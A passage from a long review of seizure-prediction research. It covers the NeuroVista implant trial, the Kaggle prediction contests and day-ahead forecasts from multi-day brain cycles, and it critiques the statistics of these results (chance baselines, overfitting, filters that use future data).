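The true sensitivity could therefore be as low as 29%, slightly less than the 31% expected from random warnings. The two calculations disagree slightly because the interval allows for error in both directions. If patient 2 had had one more seizure without a warning, the system would have predicted three out of four, a result that chance produces about 9% of the time.

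Patient 14's red light was on only 3% of the time, or about 43 minutes a day. The lower limit for the sensitivity is again 29%, but this is almost ten times the 3% expected from random warnings. Random warnings would catch all three seizures only about once in 37,000 tries. We can be fairly confident that this patient's warnings were informative, but we don't know whether they would have caught a third of later seizures or nearly all of them.

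For the patients with many seizures, the estimates of sensitivity are more precise, but the results are weaker. Patient 10's sensitivity was 54%, which is known to within about ten percentage points and cannot plausibly be explained by chance. Even so, almost half of this patient's seizures came without a red light.

The blue light's results also need to be compared with chance. DiLorenzo and colleagues report a "negative predictive value" of 100% in four of the five patients who had the blue light and 98% in the fifth. In patient 1, the light was on for just 7% of the time, so random blue periods would have had a 60% chance of avoiding all seven seizures. The 98% is for patient 9 and is consistent with one of 49 seizures occurring during blue periods. If that reading is right, the blue light did very well in the patient whose red light failed, because it was on for 48% of the time and random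 blue periods would have contained about 23 seizures.

### How much "better than chance" means here

The trial compared its warnings with random ones, not with a simple timer. Stacey (2018), in *Seizure Prediction Is Possible*, notes that later work on the trial's recordings found daily and longer-term seizure patterns that can improve forecasts. The figures above don't show how much the 16 electrodes added to what could be predicted from time alone.

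The seizures were also not independent, which violates an assumption of the binomial formula. Cook, Varsavsky and colleagues studied the eight participants with more than 400 recorded events. The participants' median time between events ranged from 3 minutes to 13 hours. In five of the six patients whose data were stable enough to analyze, short intervals tended to follow short ones, and long intervals to follow long ones, over periods from half an hour to 40 days.

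Counting only lead seizures removes short clusters, but not longer runs of days with frequent seizures. A red light that stays on through such a run can catch several seizures with one correct guess. The true probabilities are therefore higher than those in the table. The difference hardly matters for patient 10, but it could easily raise patient 2's probability from 3% to above the 5% limit.

Patients could also act on the warnings. In the interim report in Neurology Reviews, the trial's leader, Mark Cook, said that some participants were taking medication when their light changed. Suppose a patient would have ten seizures without the drug, and the red light precedes eight of them. If the drug prevents half of those eight, the patient has six seizures, four of them with a warning. The measured sensitivity is then 67% instead of 80%, and the four warnings that allowed the patient to prevent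 a seizure count as false alarms.

Patient 14 may be an example. The magazine article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* identifies her as Rita Leggett, who was 49 when she received the implant. She took anti-seizure medication whenever the warning light came on and told the magazine that as a result she did not have seizures. The trial recorded three seizures for her in the advisory phase, so the drug can't have prevented all of them. It may have prevented others, which would make her low seizure count partly a result of the warnings, but there was no comparison group to test this. Veeva's *Seizure Advisory System Feasibility Study*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists a single group of participants and no masking.

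Warning times also varied widely, from 5 minutes to 16 hours before a seizure, with an average of 114 minutes. To illustrate perfect sensitivity, DiLorenzo and colleagues show a 19-day stretch with eight red periods and three seizures, which came 6, 15 and 30 minutes after the light turned red. The other five warnings were false.

### Drift and retraining

DiLorenzo and colleagues reported that many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months, and that performance mostly stayed stable with retraining. The advisory assessment also lasted four months, so it tested each algorithm for roughly as long as the developers expected it to work. The results don't show how well an algorithm would do if nobody updated it for a year.

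Retraining also needs new seizures, so in people who rarely have them, the old algorithm could go out of date before there were enough to retrain it.

Drift may be even faster than this. In a later study that Stacey discusses, Kiral-Kornek and colleagues trained a neural network on the trial's recordings and kept updating it. It worked best when they used only the latest 30 days of data. Stacey takes this as a sign that the EEG changes from month to month in a way that researchers had not recognized.

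The cause of the drift is unclear. DiLorenzo and colleagues suggest that the disease may progress, but say longer studies are needed to tell. Anti-seizure drugs are another possible cause. Some features changed with the drug level in the body, and some became less sensitive as it rose, so NeuroVista left the unstable features out of the final algorithms. On a hospital ward, these features could have looked like good predictors.

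Surgery also changed the signal. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, the first recordings looked so unlike normal or epileptic activity that the researchers almost abandoned the trial. They later concluded that the brain was reacting to the operation, and the disturbance settled after a couple of months. If this reaction is common, hospital recordings from inside the skull end before it settles, so an algorithm trained on them may not work well on the same brain three months later.

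### Diaries that did not match the EEG

The trial chose patients based on the seizure counts they reported, which were badly wrong. DiLorenzo and colleagues divided the monthly number each patient reported at enrollment by the number the implant recorded. The ratio ranged from 0.06 to 13.51, where 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 13 patients with a ratio, nine had reported too few seizures and four too many, and only three were within a factor of two of the recorded number.

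| Patient | Reported per month | Recorded per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 126.65 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 4 | 52.28 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 5 | 6.28 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.52 | 1.97 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.37 | 13.51 |

All 13 patients' diaries showed the required two to 12 seizures a month, but the implant recorded a rate in that range for only three of them.

Patients can't write down seizures they don't notice. Patient 3 had complained of drowsiness in the morning, and the implant recorded 10 to 20 seizures a night that nobody had reported. Many people also lose awareness during a seizure and don't remember it afterwards. Diaries can also overcount seizures, sometimes for a different reason. Patient 12, who had the highest ratio, turned out to have some psychogenic seizures, which look like epileptic ones but do not come from abnormal electrical discharges. The diary may have recorded the attacks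 accurately, even though only some of them were epileptic.

The size of the mismatch also depends on what the researchers count as a seizure. Cook, Varsavsky and colleagues included electrical events without visible symptoms. One man in their data had 4,561 events in 650 days, or over 200 a month. He is almost certainly patient 12, because his age, seizure focus and drugs are the same. Patient 12 had only 0.37 seizures a month in the other count. By the broader definition, he reported about 40 times too few seizures, rather than 13 times too many.

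The two counts in the table also come from different periods, because patients gave their estimates before surgery. Seizure rates vary over time, which could explain a ratio of 0.80 or even 1.97 but can't plausibly explain one of 0.06.

A prediction algorithm trained on diary entries would learn from these errors. DiLorenzo and colleagues found that leaving a seizure unmarked harmed training as much as marking one that hadn't happened, because the software treats the minutes before an unmarked seizure as safe. The errors also distort tests scored against a diary, since a warning before a seizure that the patient sleeps through counts as a false alarm.

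### What the patients gained

In their abstract, Cook, O'Brien and colleagues report no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life four months after implantation. This result is hard to interpret because some patients may have spent most of those months collecting data, without receiving warnings. The researchers had planned to measure these outcomes four months after the warnings began.

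The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. With ten patients measured before and after, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about as large as one standard deviation. Opposite reactions could also cancel out in the average. Leggett said that she and the device "became one". Another participant, Hannah Galvin, hated it from the start. Her light flashed constantly because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about, and she became depressed again.

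The trial also had benefits unrelated to prediction. In one of the three patients whose algorithms failed, the long recording helped doctors find an area of malformed brain tissue that earlier tests had missed, and surgeons removed it successfully.

But the device required an operation on the skull, which carried risks. The trial's primary endpoint was safety, and Cook, O'Brien and colleagues counted 11 device-related adverse events in the first four months. Two were serious: one device moved out of place, and one patient had a buildup of fluid. Two more serious events followed within the first year, an infection and a reaction at the implant site.

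NeuroVista funded the trial, and four of the coauthors worked for the company. Its staff also trained the algorithms and helped label the seizures, which gave them some opportunity to influence the score. But they could not change a light after the patient had seen it, and the choice between the narrow and broad seizure counts changed average sensitivity by only five percentage points. The published results include the failures and the lack of measurable benefit. The small number of patients is therefore a bigger concern than the company's involvement. The warnings beat chance in nine of the 15 people who had the operation, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 32% to 84%.

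### The end of the device

In early 2012, NeuroVista had no plans to apply for regulatory approval because its data were still preliminary. It ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial, and could not find enough new investors. According to Stacey, the device's poor performance in several patients was a large part of why both the trial and the company ended.

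The patients then had to give up their implants, including those who wanted to keep them. If a battery ran out, a wire broke or an infection set in, no company would be there to help. Leggett had lived with hers for about three years. When a journalist visited her in 2020, she cried and said she missed it.

Researchers continued to use the trial's recordings after the company closed. The recordings cover months of ordinary life, with hundreds or thousands of seizures in some patients, which no hospital collection can match. The University of Melbourne released seizure data from the trial for non-commercial research as the *Melbourne NeuroVista Seizure Prediction Trial* collection, and a later open contest used recordings from the three patients whose seizures had been hardest to predict.

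## Open contests scored on recordings held back from the entrants

In an open contest, algorithms are scored by the organizers rather than by the people who built them. The organizers release one set of recordings with the seizures marked, for training, and a second set without the marks. Entrants submit a risk score for each part of the second set, and the organizers compare the scores with the hidden answers. Entrants therefore can't pick electrodes or a threshold to suit the test seizures, or drop the patients for whom prediction fails. The organizers also know how many attempts were made, which outsiders rarely know about an ordinary study.

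Entrants can do some tuning on the test data even when its labels are hidden. The two largest contests, in 2014 and 2016, ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. During each contest, a public leaderboard showed every team's score on part of the test set, so teams could try many versions and keep the ones that raised their score. The remaining, private part decided the final ranking. Ira Korshunova, who entered in 2014, found it easy to overfit the public part. Some single models with high public scores did unexpectedly badly on the private part, and the standings changed a lot. Korshunova's final entry, which averaged 11 models, fell only from an AUC of 0.811 on the public part to 0.784 on the private part.

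The private part of the test data was also not fully separate from the public part. According to *Ensembling crowdsourced seizure prediction algorithms using long-term human intracranial EEG* (Reuben, Karoly and colleagues, 2019), the organizers of the 2016 contest drew the private part at random from the ten-minute test clips. If they drew 70% of the clips one by one, a private clip from the hour before a seizure would have an 83% chance of sharing that hour with at least one public clip. An algorithm tuned to that public clip would probably do well on the private one too.

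Even with a completely separate test set, the winner's score would be too high on average, because the best of several thousand scores is probably partly due to luck. The only remedy is to test the winners again on new recordings, as the organizers of both Kaggle contests did.

### The contests of 2007, 2009 and 2014

The first two contests accompanied workshops on seizure prediction and had fewer than ten entrants. They used continuous intracranial recordings from three people, and no entry beat chance, according to Kuhlmann and colleagues.

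The American Epilepsy Society's 2014 contest was far larger. In *Crowdsourcing reproducible seizure forecasting in human and canine epilepsy*, Brinkmann, Wagenaar and colleagues (2016) count 654 participants, who made 17,856 submissions, about 27 each. The recordings came from two people and from five dogs with naturally occurring epilepsy.

Entrants received ten-minute clips instead of continuous recordings. The preictal clips covered the hour from 65 to 5 minutes before a seizure. *Supervised filters for EEG signal in naturally occurring epilepsy forecasting* explains that the organizers left out the last five minutes to leave time for a fast-acting drug after a warning, and to keep seizure activity out of the clips if the expert had marked the onset too late. The training clips were in sequence, but the organizers shuffled the test clips.

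The winning entry in 2014 had an AUC of 0.84, up from chance level in 2009. The rise can't be credited to better algorithms alone, because the subjects and the form of the data had both changed.

After the contest, the top ten participants classified a new set of clips. Their AUCs fell by 6.5% on average, with individual drops from 0.3% to 20.2%. Kuhlmann and colleagues report an 8% drop for the winner, which would bring its AUC down to about 0.77. These drops are mild compared with those in the chaos-theory studies, and suggest that most of the top entries had learned something that carried over to new recordings. But the new clips came from the same dogs and people, so the test couldn't establish whether the algorithms would work on new subjects.

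Partway through the contest, the organizers also let entrants use the test clips to calibrate their predictions. Korshunova rescaled each subject's scores to run from 0 to 1 across the whole test set, which can raise the AUC slightly, by about 0.01. A live device could not do this, because it would need scores from recordings that had not yet been made.

### The three hardest NeuroVista patients

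The 2016 contest used recordings from three NeuroVista patients, all women, whose implants had recorded 1,139 seizures in 1,326 days. The University of Melbourne's *Crowdsourcing algorithms to predict epileptic seizures* reports that 646 participants in 478 teams submitted more than 10,000 algorithms. The best algorithm had an AUC of 0.81.

Eight of the top teams then ran their algorithms on almost 60,000 further clips from the same patients, equal to about 415 days of EEG. The table below gives the results from Reuben and colleagues. The winner's scores for each patient come from Müller, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?*

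| Patient | Contest winner, contest clips | Best single team, held-out clips | Best combination of teams, held-out clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.726 | 0.735 |
| All clips together | 0.81 | 0.766 | 0.785 |

The overall AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.77, but the ranking of patients by difficulty changed. Patient 3 looked easiest in the contest but was hardest on the held-out clips, while patient 1's AUC rose from near chance to 0.78. Part of the change for patient 1 may come from comparing one team with the best of eight.

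The contest's small test set can explain most of the rest. It had 60 preictal clips per patient, or ten hours. If we count each preictal hour as one observation, the 95% margin of error for a single patient's AUC is between ±0.14 and ±0.19. The held-out set had over a hundred preictal hours per patient, which reduces the margin to less than ±0.05. The three patients' held-out scores, from 0.73 to 0.83, are therefore the most reliable results from either Kaggle contest, and all are clearly better than chance.

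The winner's overall score of 0.81 is also higher than the 0.72 average of its three patient scores. This can happen because the overall AUC compares clips from different patients. Patient 1 supplied a third of the preictal test clips but only 9% of the interictal ones. An entry that ignored the EEG and ranked the patients by their share of preictal training clips would have had an overall AUC of 0.65, and about 0.61 on the held-out clips.

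Reuben and colleagues report that the top algorithms raised sensitivity by 90% over the original trial, with the same time in warning. This is a relative increase, so a sensitivity of 30% would rise to 57%. Some improvement was likely in any new test because the organizers had picked patients with poor results in the trial, and poor results are partly due to chance. The trial's algorithm had also run live, while the contest algorithms ran on stored clips.

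### Combining the best algorithms

If the leading algorithms make different mistakes, combining them should cancel some of those mistakes. Reuben and colleagues tried all 247 possible groups of two or more of the eight teams' algorithms. For each group, they trained a small neural network on the private contest clips to combine the algorithms' scores for a clip into a single score, then tested it on the held-out clips.

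The best group, made up of three teams, had an overall AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.766 for the best single team. After correction for multiple comparisons, no group was significantly better than the best single algorithm.

Without the correction, 58 ensembles passed. But Reuben and colleagues ran each group with six settings, for a total of 1,482 versions, so about 4% passed. A test at the customary 5% limit would pass about that many by chance. They also compared the 58 with a team whose AUC was 0.762, slightly below that of the best single team.

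Reuben and colleagues conclude that the winning algorithms had probably reached an upper limit on performance for these patients, at least for machine learning that treats the brain as a black box. They also report that combining dissimilar algorithms worked no better than combining similar ones. If each team had found a different part of the warning signal, combining dissimilar algorithms should have helped more.

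The evidence for a limit is weaker than the evidence for the 0.77 itself. A nonsignificant gain of 0.02 could still be real, because the correction for 247 comparisons makes small gains very hard to confirm. Some of the teams' entries were already combinations, including one of 11 algorithms from four people, which left less to gain from combining them further. The combining network also had little data to learn from. The contest's test set contained 205 usable clips for patient 1, so the network may have missed good weights.

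Any limit would also apply only to what entrants could learn from clips without timestamps. Reuben and colleagues multiplied the scores by the probability of a seizure at the time of day each clip was recorded, and one team's overall AUC rose from 0.762 to 0.797. This simple step helped more than any combination of algorithms. They accept that the limit may not lie in the patients' brains, and suggest training separate algorithms for different types of seizure.

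### Two algorithms with the same false alarms

Müller and colleagues also looked for a limit by checking whether two very different algorithms make the same mistakes. One computed standard EEG features and passed them to a small neural network, and the other was a deep network that worked directly on the raw signal. They tested both on 12 subjects: four dogs from the 2014 contest, the three patients from 2016, and five patients with continuous hospital recordings from Dresden.

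Both algorithms beat chance in nine of the 12 subjects. To compare their mistakes, Müller and colleagues measured each algorithm's error on a clip as the distance between its score and the correct label (1 for preictal, 0 for interictal). They then correlated the two algorithms' errors, giving more weight to clips that at least one algorithm got badly wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

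The correlation was above 0.5 in seven subjects. In three of the other five, at least one algorithm failed to predict seizures at all. In one Dresden patient, both algorithms gave false alarms from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the same day. Müller and colleagues also removed the clips that one algorithm misjudged and scored the other on the remaining clips. In one dog, this raised the second algorithm's AUC, while removing the same number of clips chosen at random made almost no difference.

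The significance test exaggerates how unlikely these correlations are to arise by chance. It shuffles single clips, but the real scores drift slowly over hours, and two unrelated signals that drift slowly often seem to match over a few days. Still, chance is a poor explanation for correlations this strong in seven subjects.

Müller and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the EEG changed in the time between the training and test recordings. Suppose the training data included no nights of poor sleep, and the patient's EEG after such a night resembles their preictal recordings. Any algorithm trained on those data would then give false alarms after a bad night. Similarly, the algorithms would all miss seizures of a type absent from the training data. If this explanation is right, more varied training data might reduce these errors, but a better classifier wouldn't.

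The other explanation is that some of the false alarms correctly detected a state in which a seizure was likely. The brain may enter such a state, which Müller and colleagues call proictal, without a seizure always following. When none follows, the period is labeled interictal, so an algorithm that recognizes the state loses points.

One patient's shared false alarms followed a daily rhythm, which fits both explanations because the EEG and seizure risk can both vary with the time of day. The first explanation accounts for more of the evidence, since the algorithms also missed the same seizures. Müller and colleagues suggest that these misses may have occurred because the true warning period was shorter or longer than the hour they assumed.

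Researchers could also use the proictal explanation to excuse any false alarm, much as they could use hidden seizure activity to excuse the misses in the early chaos-theory studies, so it needs a quantitative test. If shared alarms mark hours with a 20% risk of a seizure, seizures should follow about 20 of every 100 such hours and a far smaller share of other hours. The contest clips can't be used for this test because they have no times, and the Dresden recordings have too few seizures, only 3 to 27 per patient. Müller and colleagues propose a more direct method: stimulating the brain with electrical or magnetic pulses and measuring how easily it responds.

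The Dresden results also show that a high AUC can mean little when it is based on very few seizures. The two algorithms scored 0.97 and 0.88 in one patient, and 0.23 and 0.22 in another, far worse than chance. Each of these patients had six preictal test clips, the equivalent of a single seizure.

### Ten-minute clips and continuous recordings

Kuhlmann and colleagues concede that clips are less suitable than continuous data, but clips made the contests manageable for entrants and organizers. Clips also make prediction easier in some respects. Müller and colleagues, who prepared the Dresden recordings in broadly the same way as the contests, took interictal clips only from times at least four hours from any seizure and discarded the hour after each seizure. A warning device has to keep working through the hours these rules exclude.

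Clips also make seizures seem more common than they are. Preictal data made up 28% of patient 1's test set in 2016, but only about 2% of the three patients' full recordings. As with the hospital recordings, there is too little interictal data to tell how many of the warnings would be false in daily life.

In other respects, clips make the task harder. The test clips were in random order, so entrants couldn't use the time of day or check whether the risk had been rising over the past hour. For the same reason, no one can calculate time in warning from the published clips.

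The contest organizers returned to the full record to test one of the contest algorithms in *Crowdsourcing and Independently Evaluating Seizure Prediction Solutions Via Epilepsyecosystem.org* (Razavi, Cook and Kuhlmann, 2021). They chose the second-place entry because it ran fastest. Its AUC averaged 0.51 across the three patients, which is about chance. They traced the problem to the training data, 98% of which were now interictal. After they discarded enough interictal data to lower that share to 90%, the AUC rose to 0.75.

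The recovery suggests that the algorithm could still find the signal in a full recording. But a user who ran it on all the data would have got 0.51, and Razavi and colleagues found the remedy only after seeing that poor result.

In *Multiscale predictive modeling robustly improves the accuracy of pseudo-prospective seizure forecasting*, Acharya, Conrad and colleagues (2025) tested six existing algorithms on continuous recordings from five patients in a Philadelphia hospital, each with at least ten lead seizures. Two of the algorithms had done well in Kaggle contests. Whenever an algorithm's risk score passed a threshold, a warning came on for 30 minutes. The researchers varied the threshold, plotted sensitivity against time in warning and measured the area under that curve. An area of 1 would mean that the algorithm caught every seizure with almost no time in warning.

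The median area was about 0.35. Acharya and colleagues found the chance level by training the algorithms on shuffled labels, which gave roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The existing algorithms, which often reach an AUC of 0.8 on selected clips, performed at about chance level here.

Acharya and colleagues then added two steps to each algorithm without changing the algorithm itself. Normally a classifier *f* turns the current EEG features *x*(*t*) into a risk score. The first added step uses the last 5 to 15 minutes of each feature to predict its value some time *s* ahead, and the classifier scores the predicted features instead:

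$$\hat{x}(t+s) = h\big(x(t),\, x(t-1),\, \ldots,\, x(t-l+1)\big), \qquad q(t+s) = f\big(\hat{x}(t+s)\big)$$

Here *h* is the prediction model, *l* is the number of past values it uses, and *q* is the risk score. The second step passes the last 15 minutes of risk scores to another classifier, which can distinguish a steady rise from a brief spike.

The first step works only if the features can be predicted. Ten seconds ahead, over 99% of them could be predicted better than by guessing their average. Ten minutes ahead, 35% could, and a few could still be predicted half an hour ahead. The features most important to the classifiers' output also tended to be the most predictable. On average, the first step raised the area under the curve by 28%, and both steps together raised it by 51%, to a median of about 0.5.

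All the information in a predicted feature was already in the past EEG, so the gain must come from using more than the two minutes of recording given to the original classifiers. The longer recording also averages out some of the noise. Using it is sensible, but contest entrants could not look back more than ten minutes because the clips were shuffled.

The size of the gain is less certain. For each combination of patient and algorithm, Acharya and colleagues compared the original with 11 other versions and reported the one that did best on the test data. If all 12 were equally good, the original would do best in one case in 12, so an improvement in 29 of the 30 cases is close to what luck would produce. Some training seizures also came later in the recording than the test seizures, so the test wasn't fully in time order.

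The chance level is also disputable. Random warnings should have a sensitivity equal to the fraction of time spent in warning, which gives an area of 0.5. Acharya and colleagues attribute their lower chance level to the fixed 30-minute warnings, but the length of a warning shouldn't change the average result. Measured against 0.5, even the improved algorithms did no better than random warnings. The patients were also in hospital and had few seizures each, and Acharya and colleagues expect better results from long recordings made at home.

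### Lehnertz's objection and the organizers' case

Lehnertz criticized the habit of trying many methods until one looks significant, and thought competitions had helped spread it. He also complained that many studies paid too little attention to how seizures arise. Because he thought the EEG alone might not reveal this, he wanted to combine it with signals from other parts of the body and data on behavior.

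In Medical Xpress (2018), Levin Kuhlmann, one of the organizers, called the 2016 contest a huge success and pointed to the number of teams and algorithms it had attracted. *Epilepsyecosystem.org* (Kuhlmann, Karoly and colleagues, 2018), the paper on the contest, reports that different algorithms worked best for different patients and presents this as support for patient-specific algorithms. The organizers kept the data available on a website of the same name so that others could continue the work.

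The two sides agree on more than this suggests. In the 2018 review they wrote together, Lehnertz and Kuhlmann credit the contests with advancing the field but also warn that some of the many algorithms may have done well by chance.

The statistical objection doesn't undermine the finding that the algorithms beat chance on the held-out recordings. Only eight teams took part in that test, and luck among eight can't produce AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 with over a hundred preictal hours per patient. The objection still applies to the ranking, because after correcting for multiple comparisons the organizers could not identify a single best algorithm for any of the three patients, only groups of algorithms that did better than others. Picking one winner per patient would therefore be partly guesswork, and only that patient's later seizures would fairly test the choice.

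The contests did little to address Lehnertz's other complaint. Entrants won by raising the AUC, whether or not they could say what their algorithms had detected, and if nobody understands an algorithm, nobody can tell from it which other patients it might suit. The organizers nevertheless concluded that clinically relevant prediction is possible in a wider range of patients than previously thought. *Prediction of Seizure Recurrence. A Note of Caution* (2021) objects that the contest had only three patients. Their seizures were hard to predict, which makes the result more impressive, but all three had entered the trial because their seizures were frequent and drugs didn't control them.

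## Forecasting from multi-day brain cycles, with and without future data

The contest algorithms looked for changes in the hour before a seizure. Other researchers have tried to forecast seizures from cycles in brain activity that last days or weeks, and by 2021 these forecasts seemed to work a day ahead in most patients. However, the software that extracted the cycles also used data recorded after the time of the forecast. When Yang and colleagues restricted the software to past data in *Seizure forecasting with epilepsy cycles* (2026), the day-ahead forecasts no longer beat chance in any patient.

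### What years of counting revealed

Most of the evidence for these cycles comes from the RNS System, an implanted stimulator made by NeuroPace. It saves only snippets of the EEG, but it also keeps an hourly count of abnormal discharges. Most of these discharges are brief, occur between seizures, and go unnoticed by the patient. A month has 720 counts, while many patients have only a few seizures in that time, so a slow rhythm is much easier to see in the counts than in the seizures.

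In 2018 Maxime Baud, Vikram Rao and colleagues analyzed these counts in 37 patients. They confirmed the daily cycles that doctors already knew about (Wyss Center, *Recurrent brain activity patterns predict seizures in patients with epilepsy*) and found longer cycles, most commonly of 20 to 30 days (The Scientist, *Long term brain rhythms offer possibility of predicting seizures*). Seizures tended to come while the count was rising. Leguia, Andrzejak and colleagues studied 222 adults with up to ten years of data and found daily seizure cycles in 89%, multi-day cycles in 60% and yearly cycles in 12% (*Seizure Cycles in Focal Epilepsy*, 2021).

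### From a cycle to a probability

Forecasting from a cycle requires its current phase, which is the position within the cycle expressed as an angle. If 0° is the peak of the discharge count, 180° is the trough and 270° is halfway up the next rise. The software first applies a band-pass filter to remove fluctuations much shorter or longer than the cycle from the hourly counts, then calculates the phase from the smooth wave that remains.

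A statistical model then learns from past seizures which phase is dangerous. In its simplest form, the expected number of seizures per day is

$$\lambda(t) = e^{\,\mu + \kappa \cos(\theta(t) - \theta_0)}$$

Here *θ*(*t*) is the phase on day *t*, *θ*₀ is the phase at which risk is highest, *μ* sets the overall seizure rate and *κ* sets how strongly the risk depends on the cycle. The probability of at least one seizure that day is 1 − e^(−*λ*). If e^*μ* is 0.1 and *κ* is 1, the probability is 24% on the highest-risk day of the cycle and 4% on the lowest-risk day. Such a forecast could help someone decide when to go swimming, although the highest-risk day usually passes without a seizure.

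### The study of 175 patients

Proix, Truccolo and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting seizure risk in adults with focal epilepsy*, tested this approach on 175 adults with the RNS System. They used a point-process model, which treats seizures as events in time whose rate depends on inputs, here including the phases of the cycles, recent discharge counts and the times of recent seizures. A day with five seizures counted the same as a day with one, so clusters within a day couldn't inflate the score.

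The development cohort was 18 patients whose seizures the device had recorded, and the validation cohort was 157 participants in a nine-year trial who had kept seizure diaries. All had at least 20 seizures, more than six months of continuous counts, and seizures on fewer than half of their days.

Each patient's model was trained on the first 60% of the record, or the first 480 days if that was shorter. All later days, 211,005 in total, were used for testing. This is far more data than any of the hospital studies had.

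The table shows how many patients had day-ahead forecasts that beat chance, depending on the model's input.

| Input to the model | Development group (18) | Validation group (157) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of multi-day cycles | 15 | 103 |
| Recent discharge counts | 0 | 51 |
| Recent seizures | 2 | 43 |
| Day of the week | 0 | 0 |

The author manuscript gives 104 instead of 103 for the validation group, but Physician's Weekly also reports 103 from the published version. Three days ahead, the cycle forecasts still beat chance in 2 of the 18 patients in the development group and 61 of the 157 in the validation group. Hourly forecasts, which also used the daily cycle and the usual times of past seizures, beat chance in all 18 development patients.

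The forecasts were useful but far from precise. Proix and colleagues measured the area under a curve of sensitivity against time in warning, where 0.5 is about chance. Among patients whose forecasts beat chance, the median area was 0.74 in the development group and 0.70 in the validation group. Among all patients, it was 0.73 and 0.66. The median Brier skill score for the whole validation group was 0.07 relative to shuffled forecasts, a weak benchmark. Forecast probabilities above 25% tended to be too high.

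The periods of raised risk typically lasted three to nine days. In the discussion, Proix and colleagues write that seizures were 9.4 times as likely during these periods in the development group and 3.7 times as likely in the validation group. Their results section has the two figures the other way round.

The models were trained only on earlier data, but they also needed the current phase as an input on every test day. Proix and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they used an "accurate but non-causal estimation of the instantaneous phases", so the phase for a given day depended partly on discharges that came later. The test was therefore not fully pseudo-prospective. For this and other reasons, Proix and colleagues describe their conclusions as hypothesis-generating rather than clinical evidence.

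In the table, only the forecasts based on cycle phases needed future data. In the development group, forecasts based on recent discharges or recent seizures almost never beat chance.

### Why a centered filter needs the future

A moving average is the simplest filter that shows the problem. To smooth the discharge count *x* over 11 days, a centered filter averages the day itself with the five days before and the five days after:

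$$y(t) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=-5}^{5} x(t+k)$$

A peak in the smoothed wave then falls on the same day as the peak in the underlying cycle. But the value for today can't be calculated until five days from now. A causal filter has to make do with the last 11 days:

$$y_{\text{causal}}(t) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=0}^{10} x(t-k) = y(t-5)$$

This produces exactly the same wave, five days late. On a 20-day cycle, the delay is

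$$\frac{5}{20} \times 360^\circ = 90^\circ$$

or a quarter of a cycle. Suppose the patient in the earlier example is at greatest risk on day 10, and the software reads the delayed wave as though it were current.

| Day of the cycle | True risk | Forecast with a five-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 15 | 10% | 24% |
| 20 | 4% | 10% |

The forecast peaks when the danger is already half over. A warning that is on for the ten days around day 15 catches half of the seizures, the same share as a random warning that is on half the time. A delay of a quarter of a cycle therefore makes the forecast useless, and a longer delay could make it worse than chance.

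Correcting for this delay fails when the length of the cycle changes. If the cycle always lasted exactly 20 days, a model trained on the delayed wave would learn that seizures come a quarter of a cycle before the wave's peak, and the forecasts would be as good as they were without the delay.

The filters that researchers use to isolate a cycle also tend to have longer delays than this moving average. To separate a 20-day cycle from a 30-day one, a filter has to cover several cycles. A symmetric filter that covers 60 days has a delay of 30 days, so the software must project the 20-day cycle forward by one and a half cycles. If the cycle slowed to 25 days during the delay, it completed only 1.2 cycles, and the forecast is off by 0.3 of a cycle, more than in the table.

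Other causal filters have shorter delays, but they delay fast and slow fluctuations by different amounts, which distorts the wave. The Hilbert transform, the usual method for reading the phase, also uses the whole recording, so a causal filter alone doesn't make the forecast causal.

Using future data removes the lag, but it can also give the forecast information about the seizure it is supposed to predict. If discharges stay high for several days around a seizure, a centered filter estimating today's phase includes the high counts that follow tomorrow's seizure.

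The surrogate test in the 2021 study could not detect this. It compared the real forecasts with forecasts from scrambled cycles, which had no relation to the seizures. If the real discharges are related to seizures at all, a forecast that uses future discharges can beat the scrambled forecasts, even if past discharges alone don't help predict seizures.

### The same forecasts without future data

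To measure how much future data affects forecasts, Yang and colleagues extracted daily and multi-day cycles from the discharge counts of 18 patients with the RNS System. They did this twice, once with filters that also used later data and once with filters that used only past data. They then made forecasts with Poisson regression, the same general type of model that Proix and colleagues used in 2021. The patients may also be the same, since Proix and colleagues had promised to publish the data of their 18 development patients.

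| Hourly forecasts | With future data | Past data only |
|---|---|---|
| Median AUC | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Time in warning | 35% | 60% |
| Patients above chance | 89% (16 of 18) | 72% (13 of 18) |

The AUC's margin over chance (0.5) fell by half, and time in warning rose from about eight hours a day to more than 14. Daily forecasts that used future data performed about as well as in earlier studies, but those that used only past data didn't beat chance in any of the 18 patients. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the delay and to the distortion of the cycles, and conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well such forecasts work.

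The hourly forecasts probably still worked because the daily cycle always lasts about 24 hours, so a model can learn to correct for the delay. But if so, time of day alone might predict seizures almost as well. Proix and colleagues tested hourly forecasts based only on the times of day of each patient's past seizures. These beat chance in 11 of 18 patients, with a median AUC of 0.62 in those 11. This is close to the 0.63 that Yang and colleagues got from discharge counts, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same patients.

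Day-ahead forecasting may still be possible for some patients, despite the clear result of zero out of 18. The 95% confidence interval reaches 19%, so nearly one in five such patients might benefit. In the validation group of the 2021 study, forecasts from recent discharges beat chance in 51 of 157 patients without using cycle phases. Perhaps a third of patients therefore have some day-ahead predictability that doesn't depend on future data, although their forecasts were weak, with a median AUC of 0.62.

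Nobody has published the same comparison for the 157 patients in the validation group. Their data belong to NeuroPace and aren't available to other researchers. The figure of 103 is therefore still the best evidence from a large group that seizures are linked to multi-day cycles, but it doesn't show how many of these patients could have received a useful forecast.

### Which results are affected

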